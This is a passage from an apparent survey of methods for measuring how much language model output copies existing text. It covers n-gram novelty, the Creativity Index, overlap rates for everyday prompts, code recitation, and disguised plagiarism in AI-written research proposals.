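They set $r$ to 0.9 and $q$ to about 0.29, and concluded that nearly all runs of 23 or more tokens should be new. The size of the corpus has little effect on this threshold. For OLMo 2's training data, which is about 14 times as large, the same reasoning raises it by only two or three tokens. The bound doesn't apply to predictable text such as licenses.

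Merrill and colleagues therefore compared the models with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. About 93% of 10-grams from Pythia-12B were new, against 98% in the later human text. For 2-grams, 8% of the model's were new, against 5% in the human text. The two percentages crossed at around four tokens. RAVEN had found the opposite pattern, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and training sets may explain the change.

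Larger models also produced less novel text at every n. The non-novel suffix averaged 4.18 tokens in text from the smallest Pythia model, 6.19 in text from the largest and 4.74 in the human text. These figures are for ordinary random sampling, and stricter decoding lowers novelty much further.

The gap of five percentage points is evidence that Pythia repeats its training data more than people do, but it may overstate the difference. Many of the repeated passages were software licenses and standard code. One 64-token piece of the Apache License occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Reddit posts and scientific papers rarely contain such text, so some of the gap may come from the kind of document rather than from who wrote it.

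An average can also hide a copied passage. Suppose a 1,000-token story has one copied run of 60 tokens and no other match of 10 tokens or more. Only 51 of its 991 10-grams lie inside the copied run, so its 10-novelty is about 95%, which is higher than Pythia's average. The longest non-novel suffix, at 60 tokens, makes the copying obvious. Similarly, when Merrill and colleagues prompted Pythia with the first 100 tokens of a training document, the n-novelty curves barely moved, but the longest match grew from 376 tokens to 976.

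### The Creativity Index

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web. Their basic measure is L-uniqueness, the share of words that are not part of any matching run of at least L words. If the letters of "lloyd" stand for words, its 2-uniqueness is 2/5, because the matches "ll" and "lo" cover the first three letters and leave two. Its 2-novelty was 2/4, and the two scores are not interchangeable because L-uniqueness counts words while n-novelty counts n-grams.

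The Creativity Index adds up L-uniqueness over a range of lengths:

$$\text{Creativity Index} = \sum_{L=5}^{12} \text{uniqueness}(L)$$

On a plot of uniqueness against L, this is roughly the area under the curve. Lu, Sclar and colleagues chose the range of L because nearly every word is covered at shorter lengths and nearly none at longer ones. A published text would score zero if the corpus contained it, so they first removed documents that copied or quoted the human works they were testing.

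An algorithm called DJ Search finds the matches. It starts with the first five words and extends the run one word at a time for as long as the corpus contains it. When a run fails, the algorithm drops the first word and continues, since any longer run with the same start would also fail. The search takes at most twice as many lookups as the text has words. For runs with no exact match, the algorithm can search the most similar documents for a near-verbatim one. It represents each word by a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, pairs each important word with its closest counterpart in the other passage, and accepts the match if the average distance is small in both directions.

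Lu, Sclar and colleagues compared text from five models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat, with professional human writing. When they counted only exact matches, the human texts scored 52.2% higher for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches, an average of 66.2%. When they also counted near-verbatim matches, the gap for novels widened to 102.5%.

The human texts came from successful authors and famous speeches, so the result is weak evidence of how models compare with ordinary writers. It is also weak evidence of memorization, because runs of 5 to 12 words are much shorter than the usual minimum for claiming extraction. Matches for half the words in a machine text came from about 13 documents on average, compared with 41 for a human text. The machine texts were therefore closer to particular documents, but when matches for half of a text of a few hundred words are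 spread over 13 documents, it looks more like shared phrasing than recitation.

The effect of alignment training (later training on human preferences) is less certain. Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that it lowered the index by an average of 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when near-verbatim matches counted too. They suspect the models had settled into a style that people like. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found the opposite when they compared OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version. The share of new five-token runs rose with tuning from 41% to 71% in lines of poetry, and from 37% to 42% in story endings.

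Padmakumar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reference corpus, since they searched the models' actual training data and the earlier study searched the web. That is plausible, but they tested only one pair of models, and their outputs were much shorter than the earlier study's. There is no good reason yet to believe that alignment training generally makes text more or less novel.

### Whether a high score means creative writing

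In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers read fiction from *The New Yorker* and passages on the same subjects by two OLMo models. A small follow-up used GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers made 8,618 annotations of individual expressions, marking whether each made sense by itself, made sense in context and was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions.

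To compute the n-gram score, Saakyan and colleagues used infini-gram to find the longest run of preceding words that occurred in the training data, and checked how often the next word followed it there. Rare continuations raised the score. An increase of one standard deviation in the score nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. But about 91% of the expressions in the top quartile were not judged creative, and about 25% of those judged creative scored below the mean.

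The 91% overstates the problem, because the writers found only about 7% of expressions novel. Even a perfect scoring method would have put mostly uncreative expressions in its top quartile. The creative expressions with low scores are a more serious problem. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", a string of very common words that a writer admired for how it showed a couple's emotional distance. In contrast, GPT-5's description of a man praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored very high but made no sense in context.

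In the OLMo models' writing, expressions with higher scores were less likely to make sense in context. Human writing showed no such pattern. Rewarding a model for n-gram novelty alone might make its sentences stranger rather than better. To try to prevent this, Padmakumar and colleagues use the harmonic mean of n-gram novelty and a quality rating, which is low if either part is low. Their quality ratings come from another language model, which creates other problems.

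Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by models. The Creativity Index had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human ratings of creativity. A language model acting as judge also failed to match them. It gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity, while human readers rated the human and machine stories about equally.

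The index did better in Lu, Liu and colleagues' *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), but only on one of three tasks. On an averaged version of the index, human plot summaries scored 0.72 and machine-written ones 0.53. Unusual solutions to practical problems scored 0.76 and conventional ones 0.75, while accepted and rejected research papers both scored 0.71. In the plot-summary task, people wrote all the "creative" texts and models wrote all the "uncreative" ones, so the difference in scores may reflect who wrote the texts rather than how creative they were.

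Lu, Liu and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the settings. With one reference corpus, the gap between human and machine plots was 0.22 for runs of five words, but 0.09 when averaged over lengths from 5 to 11. At five words, the human plots scored 0.48 with that corpus and 0.65 with another. A Creativity Index therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the corpus and range of lengths used.

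None of these studies tested how well the scores detect memorized text. A dull paragraph can be entirely new, so a score can correlate weakly with creativity and still measure overlap well. But the scores can miss copying. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) notes that n-gram novelty scores can rise when only the wording changes, which is why other measures, such as the one in *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), compare meanings. In code, a model can break up a long match by renaming variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace became ineffective at finding the source of renamed code once the passage was longer than about 15 tokens.

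### Choosing a score

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does this text contain a copied passage? | The longest non-novel suffix, followed by a look at the matching document |
| Does this model repeat its training data more than people do? | n-novelty at several values of n, compared with later human text of the same kind |
| How much of this text consists of existing phrases? | L-uniqueness at a stated length, or the Creativity Index with its settings |
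| Is this text creative? | Ratings by skilled readers |

The longest match is the most useful of these measures for investigating a single suspicious story, because it leads to a passage that a person can read and judge. The averages are better for comparing models. The texts in a comparison should be about the same length.

### When the training data are secret

The developer of a closed model can run these searches privately, because OLMoTrace's method works for any model whose training data the operator holds. Everyone else has to search a stand-in, such as the recent web crawls in infini-gram mini. A long match there is good evidence that the wording already existed. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the wording is new, because the model may have learned from licensed books or private documents missing from the crawl. Novelty scores based on a stand-in are therefore likely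 to be too high.

A crawl that ends before the model's training data does will lack some of the model's sources. A crawl that ends later may contain pages the model could not have seen, including pages people wrote with the same chatbot. A match with a recent page is therefore evidence of copying only if the text was online before the model's training ended.

Because GPT-4's training data are secret and were more recent than their web corpus, Lu, Sclar and colleagues had three open models continue 150,000 sentences and used the results as the reference corpus. Human novels scored 30.3% higher for newness than GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4 writes more like other models than novelists do, but not that it copied anything, since models can share habits of phrasing without reciting a common source.

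A safer method is to run a negative control against the same stand-in corpus, using human text newer than both the crawl and the model's training data. If the model's text overlaps with the corpus much more than the human text does, the difference is worth investigating. If the two overlap equally, the model may still have copied from something outside the corpus.

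## Which ordinary requests bring back memorized text

Most people who use a chatbot ask for text such as explanations, letters and reviews, and never type in the opening of a training document. To measure how much existing text they get back, a researcher needs a large set of ordinary requests, a corpus to search and human writing for comparison. Aerni and colleagues assembled all three in 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but their method is still worth copying.

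### A procedure to copy

The developers had not disclosed what their models trained on, so the researchers searched a stand-in corpus. They worked as follows:

1. They collected 3,696 prompts for 15 writing tasks, which they grouped as creative, expository (explaining or informing) and argumentative. Reddit supplied 1,000 story ideas and 1,000 questions that called for a simple explanation. Another 1,476 prompts asked for positive, negative or unspecified reviews of 242 films and 250 books. The other 11 tasks, such as satire, news and tutorials, had 20 prompts each.
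2. They sent the prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, at a setting that allows some randomness. Greedy decoding gave almost the same results. They added no instruction to write original text, which they tested separately.
3. They searched 10 terabytes of web text, collected up to March 2022, for the longest exact match around each character of each answer.
4. They subtracted whatever the match had in common with the prompt.
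5. They counted the characters in matches that were still at least 50 characters long.
6. They ran the same search on human texts that people had posted after the models' training data ended.

If $L_i$ is the length of the longest match that covers character $i$, after the subtraction in step 4, then

$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{\text{number of characters with } L_i \geq 50}{\text{number of characters in the answer}}$$

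The subtraction matters when a prompt contains a quotation. Suppose an essay has an 80-character match with the web, and 40 of those characters came from the prompt. The match has an adjusted length of 40, which is too short to count. A 120-character match containing the same quotation has an adjusted length of 80, which is long enough. All 120 characters then count, including the quotation, because the model added a lot of existing text that wasn't in the prompt.

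### How much came back

On average, 7% to 15% of a model's text lay in matches of at least 50 characters. The two Gemini 1.5 models had the lowest shares, and Claude 3 Opus had the highest. Google's interface sometimes returned a "recitation" error instead of an answer, and the researchers excluded missing answers, so a filter may explain part of Gemini's low figure.

These averages weight every task equally, so 20 encyclopedia prompts count as much as 1,000 story ideas. A developer who wants a figure for a particular product would need to weight the tasks by how often its users request them. But the choice of prompts doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Aerni and colleagues found similar rates of matching text in 72,839 replies from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, although those replies came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

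Expository writing overlapped with text on the web at least three times as much as creative writing for every model, and up to ten times as much for some. Encyclopedia articles had the highest rate, at over 27%, followed by news about events in the training data and then tutorials. Stories written from Reddit ideas had the lowest rate, and half of them had no 50-character match. Fictional travel posts were in between, and half of them had rates above 5%.

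In Aerni and colleagues' ranking of tasks, statements of purpose and letters of recommendation came above news about recent events. This is probably because people have written millions of such letters in much the same words, and a 50-character minimum is short enough to catch their stock phrases. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write, whereas GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f" appears on only a handful of web pages. Both count equally toward the overlap rate, so a rate of 15% does not mean that the model recited 15% of its answer.

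Longer matches are better evidence of memorization, and they were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. The study produced roughly 50,000 answers, so the second figure is based on only a few. Even a 100-character match is shorter than the usual 50-token minimum, which is about 150 to 200 characters.

The longest match was a 1,170-character passage from Wikipedia, which Claude 3 Opus reproduced when asked for an encyclopedia article about black holes. Models also joined passages from different pages. In a tutorial on changing a tire, the instructions for using the jack matched one website, and the next step, removing the lug nuts, matched another. A few answers overlapped almost completely with existing text because they combined several long passages in this way.

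### Memory or common phrasing

To find out how much of the overlap came from memory, the researchers asked for 20 news articles about events from before the models' training data ended and 20 about later events. Both sets called for the same kind of writing, so stock phrases such as "officials, speaking on condition of anonymity" should appear about equally often in each. The articles about later events serve as a negative control, so any extra overlap in the articles about earlier events is a sign of memory.

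The articles about earlier events overlapped almost twice as much as those about later events. If the overlap for later events is the amount that common phrasing produces, nearly half of the overlap for earlier events came from memorized reports.

That is probably an overestimate. The search corpus ends in March 2022, so it has plenty of reports about Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in 2017, but none about the later events. A journalist's new article about Harvey would also match some of those reports by chance, because there are few ways to state where and when the storm came ashore. A comparison with new human-written articles about the same older events would have shown how much of the gap comes from such chance matches.

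Aerni and colleagues did collect human texts for three other tasks. These were 1,000 stories and 1,000 explanations posted on Reddit in reply to the same prompts, and 4,388 IMDb reviews of the same films. All dated from May 2024 or later, so none could match a copy of itself in the corpus. In each task, the median human text had an overlap rate of zero. The models' medians were as high as 7.5%, and the only medians of zero were those of the GPT models for stories.

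The *average* for human film reviews, however, was more than 7%. The researchers looked up the sources of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 were copied from older IMDb reviews and 21 from other sites. A small number of plagiarists had raised the average, so the median is a better guide to how most people write. Anyone who repeats the study should read the human texts with the most overlap before using them as a baseline.

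The study found that models reuse more existing wording than people do when writing stories and explanations. The models' overlap with existing text was highest in encyclopedia articles and tutorials, but the study had no human baseline for these. People also repeat standard definitions and commands when they write them, so the study can't show how large the difference between models and people is there.

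### What makes a passage easy to recall

Whether a model reproduces a passage depends largely on how many copies the training data contains, how large the model is and how much of the original text comes just before the passage in the prompt. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured all three effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They ran the 50-token test on the GPT-Neo models, using passages from the models' training data, the Pile, with openings of different lengths. They chose a sample with far more repeated text than the Pile as a whole, so their percentages are useful for comparisons but greatly exceed the share of the Pile that the models memorized.

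A model with ten times as many weights completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. The models more often completed passages that had more copies in the training data, though they also completed some that had only a few. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when given 450.

As a control, the researchers gave the same openings to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. General skill at prediction therefore explains only a small part of the GPT-Neo result.

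Texts with many copies online may differ from other texts in ways that also make them easier to learn. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) later avoided this problem by setting the number of copies themselves. They trained models with 3 billion weights from scratch on data that included excerpts from old books between 1 and 128 times. The models rarely recalled excerpts with few copies, and recall rose with repetition.

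One of these models learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides. Replacing the text before a gap with an unrelated passage nearly eliminated recall, while replacing the text after it had a smaller effect.

#### Passages that seem to occur only once

Sometimes a model recites a passage that a search finds only once in its training data. If one copy were enough for a model to memorize a text, anyone's blog post might come back in an answer. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) describe the Stanford AI Lab's injection experiments in full and conclude that most of these cases only appear to be memorization from a single copy.

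One study found that 94% of the passages Pythia 6.9B could complete exactly were common in the training data. Just over half of the rare ones were templates, such as a standard notice in which only a name changes, and the prompt usually supplied the part that changes. Another 21% had close variants elsewhere in the data with different spacing, punctuation or wording. The rest were predictable patterns, such as ordered numbers (17%), or combinations of common phrases (8%). An exact search counts all of these passages as rare, although the model had either been trained on nearly the same text many times or could predict the rest from the prompt.

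The group also tested single exposure directly by inserting a new passage into a model's training once, then checking at regular intervals how much of it the model could continue. At its best, Pythia 6.9B produced only about 12 tokens in a row on average, and about five when the researchers shuffled the passage's tokens into a random order. Real pretraining would probably give lower numbers because it uses larger batches (groups of examples that share one update of the weights), and larger batches weakened the effect.

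A result from Barmina and colleagues appears to conflict with this. When Comma, a base model with 7 billion weights, wrote without any prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens that occurs exactly once in its training data. But they counted only exact copies, so a passage repeated elsewhere with one name changed would also count as occurring once. Many of these passages may well have such near copies. Much larger models might still memorize text from a single copy, since recall increases with model size and the injection experiments stopped at 6.9 billion weights.

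#### Why encyclopedia articles and stories differ

These causes help explain the ranking of tasks. Many websites copy Wikipedia's article on black holes, and a model asked for an encyclopedia article on that subject is likely to begin in a similar way. It can then reproduce the rest from that opening, as may have happened with the Nginx tutorial. When a model is asked to write a story from an idea posted on Reddit last week, there is no such widely copied text for it to reproduce.

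The base models that Barmina and colleagues tested behaved similarly. After everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens, compared with 1.4% to 2.8% after sentences chosen to resemble the training data. None of these sentences occurred in the training data, so the kind of text alone made a difference. For example, an academic sentence often led to the license notice that open-access journals print.

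### Code

Code is especially easy to recall. Programmers copy standard examples from project to project, and a program may stop working if someone rewords a command. Aerni and colleagues did not ask for any programs, but some of their tutorial prompts called for examples. For six of the nine models they discuss, the longest match in any answer contained code, as it did for two more models in their appendix.

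Some of this code, such as the few lines that start any chat application built with the Socket.io library, leaves little room for originality. Other matches included arbitrary choices. Two Llama models included the same 699-character program, which prints "hi there, everyone!", in their tutorials on Tkinter, a Python toolkit for making windows and buttons.

#### Suggestions while someone is programming

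GitHub (2021) measured copying during real work, in a trial of its programming assistant Copilot by nearly 300 employees. Copilot suggests code as the programmer types. Of 453,780 suggestions for Python code, 473 shared at least 60 consecutive words and symbols (about six lines) with the training data. This count included matching code that the user had already typed.

An employee then sorted the matches by hand. Removing near duplicates left 185. The employee also set aside repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that almost everyone would write the same way. That left 41 recitations, or one for every ten weeks in which someone used Copilot for Python. The rate depends heavily on these exclusions, since counting all 185 matches would give one every two weeks.

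All 41 recitations appeared in at least 10 files in the training data, and 35 appeared in more than 100. Most came near the beginning of a file, when Copilot had little context. It once suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Barmina and colleagues later found the same tendency in OLMo 3 32B. When the model was given no prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens, and 72 of the 100 matching outputs they inspected were code or coding exercises.

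GitHub later changed Copilot so that it makes no suggestions until a file has some content. GitHub (2023) also announced a test version that shows where matching public code appears and which licenses cover it.

#### Whole programs

The rate of one recitation every ten weeks is a poor guide to current coding agents, because they can write an entire program from a description. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a written specification and an empty folder, without internet access. Each of the 186 specifications described what an existing public project does but left the internal design to the model. They then calculated what share of the 12-token sequences in each model's code also occurred in the original project.

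| Model | Tasks with over 50% overlap | Tasks with over 75% overlap | Highest overlap on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | 98.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 2 | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 1 | 91.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 14.4% |
| Six other models | 0 | 0 | 11.1% to 31.5% |

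Twelve tokens of code is a short match, and the study had no negative control with projects newer than the models. The differences between models largely make up for these weaknesses. If the specifications had forced everyone to write nearly the same code, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs would have overlapped with the originals too. Their overlap never exceeded 14.4%, yet the model completed 61.2% of the tasks, not far behind Claude Opus 5's 67.7%. It is very hard to see how another model could reach 98% overlap on the same tasks without having memorized the original code.

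Copying did not reliably produce working programs either. Claude Fable 5 succeeded slightly less often on tasks where it copied more than half its code than on the others. On such tasks, the success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for Claude Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Claude Opus 4.8, but each had only 24 or 25 of them, so those differences could be due to chance.

The specifications were unusually detailed, with a median length of nearly 17,000 characters, and each described software that already existed. Someone with an idea for a new program would probably get less copied code.

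#### Copied logic in different code

A text search misses memorized code that a model has rewritten. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for such code by comparing what programs do when run. They gave a model the first line of a function from its training data, along with some of the code before it, and let the model write the rest of the function. An AI agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs. The two versions counted as equivalent if at least 80% of the results were identical.

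As a control, the researchers used an earlier version of the same model, which had not yet trained on the code. A function counted as memorized only if the earlier version failed to reproduce it. Depending on the model and programming language, the later version reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of functions nearly word for word. It reproduced the behavior of another 0.3% to 3.4% in different code. One of these functions contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version's code gave the same results as the original on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version's code did so on none.

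Repetition also mattered for code, even when it wasn't exact. Python functions that OLMo 3 32B reproduced in new code had an average of 83 counterparts in the training data with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Removing exact duplicates from training data would therefore do little to prevent this kind of copying.

These percentages don't apply directly to ordinary requests, because the prompts contained training code. The control is also imperfect, because the later version of each model had more training in programming and may have produced some of the functions without having memorized them.

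### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 study on newer chatbots, with a wide range of everyday requests and a search of the whole web, so the 7% to 15% range describes models that few people still use. The newer studies each cover only part of the question. Barmina and colleagues could search the actual training data of OLMo 3, a 2025 model. But it is a base model, and they warn that later training could raise or lower the rate. The whole-program tests used current models but covered only code, which they compared with a single project.

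The most recent evidence on prose is in an appendix to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of AI-written research papers. GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. The researchers searched the new papers for runs of 8 and 13 words from the originals, ignoring any that were also in the abstract. They made the same comparison with an unrelated paper to estimate how much text would match by chance. They concluded that the models had not reproduced the originals, even those from a 2019 conference that were probably in the training data. The longest matches were entries in reference lists.

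That is reassuring about one kind of copying, but the researchers compared each paper only with its own source, so they would have missed sentences copied from any other paper.

A repeat of the 2024 study would need a newer corpus and a new human baseline. The baseline would be harder to find, because people now post a lot of chatbot-written text. Paying writers to answer the same prompts without AI or web access would avoid both that problem and the plagiarized film reviews.

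## Checking for borrowed ideas in new words

A writer can copy a plot but rename the characters and move them to another country, or copy a research method but change every technical term. A search for matching words will usually miss both kinds of copying.

Jokes show the problem on a small scale. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, using ten differently worded prompts and a fresh conversation for each request. Removing exact duplicates left 348 jokes, and removing opening remarks and formatting differences left 128. They then grouped jokes that used the same pun, such as two versions in which a bicycle fell over or couldn't stand up by itself because it was "two-tired". Just 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008, and the top four made up about half. All 25 were easy to find on the web.

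The most common joke, about a scarecrow who was outstanding in his field, is 14 words long, so a check with the usual 37-word minimum would miss even a word-for-word copy.

This is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem, because the prompts asked for "a joke", not a new one, and most people asked for a joke repeat one they have heard. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked for jokes on particular subjects, ChatGPT did adapt its material. In one joke, a physics student left a lab partner because there was "no chemistry", which is probably a variation on an older joke about two teachers. The version of ChatGPT they tested also dates from early 2023.

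### Research proposals

Research ideas are harder to check because few people know a field well enough to recognize the source. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked specialists in language processing to rate research ideas from people and from an AI system. The specialists had no particular reason to suspect copying. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that the AI ideas scored higher for novelty, with no significant difference in feasibility.

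Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave them one. They told 13 experts to presume that AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. There were 50 documents: 36 new proposals on 12 topics, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten sample papers by an automated research system called The AI Scientist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new proposals using Si and colleagues' software. The experts used this scale:

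| Score | Meaning | Documents with this final score | Of these, source authors replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The whole method corresponds, part by part, to one or two earlier papers | 9 (18%) | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 (18%) | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact correspondence | 16 (32%) | 4 |
| 2 | Slight resemblance, mostly new | 14 (28%) | 2 |
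| 1 | Completely new | 2 (4%) | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. When an expert gave one of these scores, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply. Twelve documents, or 24%, still had a 4 or 5 after the authors replied. For another six documents with a 4 or 5, the authors didn't reply. Including these brings the total to 36%.

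The table also implies that the experts first gave high scores to 24 documents, nearly half. Authors replied about 18 of them and lowered six to a 2 or 3. If the authors who did not reply had agreed as often as those who did, the total would be about 32%.

One document with a confirmed 5 was an example from Si and colleagues' study. It proposed "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how unsure a language model is about its answers. Each part of the method corresponded to part of a 2023 paper, under a new name. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected, became a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the overlap.

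The two studies are compatible. Reviewers can sincerely find an idea new because they haven't seen it before or because its vocabulary is unfamiliar. Their ratings are good evidence of how new an idea seems, but someone who has found its source has much better evidence of whether it is new.

#### What the 24% leaves open

Gupta and Pruthi did not give the experts any human-written proposals, so nobody knows how many of those would have received a 4 or 5 under the same instructions, though surely some would have. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared human papers from 2026 with one another in four areas of computing. They used a language model to judge whether papers agreed on the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gave more weight to rarer kinds of agreement. By this measure, a paper shared 10.5% to 13.9% of its idea with its closest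 neighbors. Because the papers were from the same year, these figures can't serve as a baseline for copying earlier work, but they show that researchers' ideas often overlap.

The instructions also encouraged the experts to find plagiarism by stating the study's hypothesis and telling them to look for the original paper to prove it. Checking with the source authors removed some of this bias, though an author may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. The experts came from Gupta and Pruthi's professional networks, worked in one field and chose three of the five proposals on their topic.

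The study can't show that the borrowed ideas came from the model's weights either. Si and colleagues' software looks up related papers and puts them in the prompt before the model proposes anything, so the model may have reworded a paper it had just been given. This makes the result weak evidence about memorization, though it is still strong evidence that AI proposals can contain uncredited methods.

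### Automatic checks

The same software has a filter that should have caught these cases. A model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds, picks the ten most similar papers, and compares each with the proposal. The filter removed only about 1% of proposals, and every document that scored 5 had passed a similar check.

To see where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as new proposals. They then measured how many disguises two models could detect:

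| What the model had to work with | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| The proposal alone | 32.7% | 1.3% |

Both models were good at recognizing a disguised paper when it was shown next to the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, detected none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. But every proposal in this test was a copy, so a program that labeled everything plagiarized would have scored 100%.

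A useful check must also let new ideas through. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested existing checks on 380 disguised versions they had made of 95 recent papers, and on 400 AI-written ideas that were missing from the earlier literature but that researchers later realized at least in part. The checks that rejected more of the disguised papers also tended to reject more of the new ideas.

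Their own program, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into at most four claims and looks for the closest claims in earlier papers. One model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, and another uses the ratings to reach a verdict. ClaimNov caught 97% of the disguised papers and rejected only 1.5% of the later-realized ideas. When the researchers added one old contribution to each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov still passed 91 of them, while the best existing check passed 76.

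However, ClaimNov compared each disguised proposal with at most 20 papers, always including the source. The 97% result therefore shows that it is very good at recognizing a source, which was already the easier part of the task. The result is little evidence that it can find one paper among millions.

### Scoring similarity of meaning

Another approach is to search the model's whole training corpus for text with a similar meaning. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Passages with similar meanings should get similar lists. If $\phi(y)$ is the embedding of an output $y$ and $C$ is the corpus, then

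$$\text{semantic novelty}(y) = \min_{d \in C}\,\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

An output has a novelty of zero if its embedding points in the same direction as the embedding of some passage in the corpus, because the cosine between them is then 1.

The researchers split the corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and find the 100 closest to each output. They then cut the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and use a slower, more precise model to find the best match for each piece. The raw scores are hard to interpret because even new human text resembles something in a large corpus, so the researchers divide each score by the median for human text of the same kind and length that is not in the corpus. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as that human text typically is, and a higher number means it is closer.

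They tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When the models continued 1,000 tokens of human text, their scores were near 1. Without such a text, their output stayed closer to their training data. Instruction-tuned models generally scored as more novel than base models, as Padmakumar and colleagues also found by counting n-grams. The larger SmolLM2 models scored as less novel than the smaller ones.

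One example from the study shows why a single answer's score should be interpreted carefully. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88, far closer to the corpus than the human reference was. But that answer is a short, common fact that nobody would call plagiarism. The instruction-tuned model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. The study counts both answers as correct, although the reference answer is that gum passes through. The second answer may score as more novel at least partly because it is doubtful advice.

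A human labeler judged which answer was more novel or creative in 149 pairs and agreed with the scores 83% of the time. That is encouraging, but the test used one person and one set of questions. The scores also depend on the choice of human text, and a different set of reference answers reversed the ranking of two models. The researchers present the scores as a way to compare models, not to identify memorized content. Preparing the two corpora took about 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

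### Old and new results in mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can often check whether a proof is correct, but this doesn't show whether anyone has proved the result before. The best-documented attempts to check this involve the problems Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand of them. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one mathematician searched online for a solution and didn't find one. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten problems for which GPT-5 found published solutions that the site had missed.

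Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Human graders could determine whether 200 of its candidate solutions were correct, and 63 were. Only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solution for five of them, and for the other three it had produced its own argument, which people later matched to earlier work. The remaining five of the 13 solutions seemed new.

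The number of seemingly new solutions had once been nine. It fell because the team and outside experts found more literature, not because anyone found mistakes. The literature search took longer than any other step. Google DeepMind (2026) later put the number of autonomous solutions at four.

The earlier sources were in unexpected places. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered problem 1089, apparently without its authors realizing that Erdős had asked the question. The answer to problem 333 followed from a theorem that Erdős had published with a coauthor in 1977, though people on social media briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for solving it.

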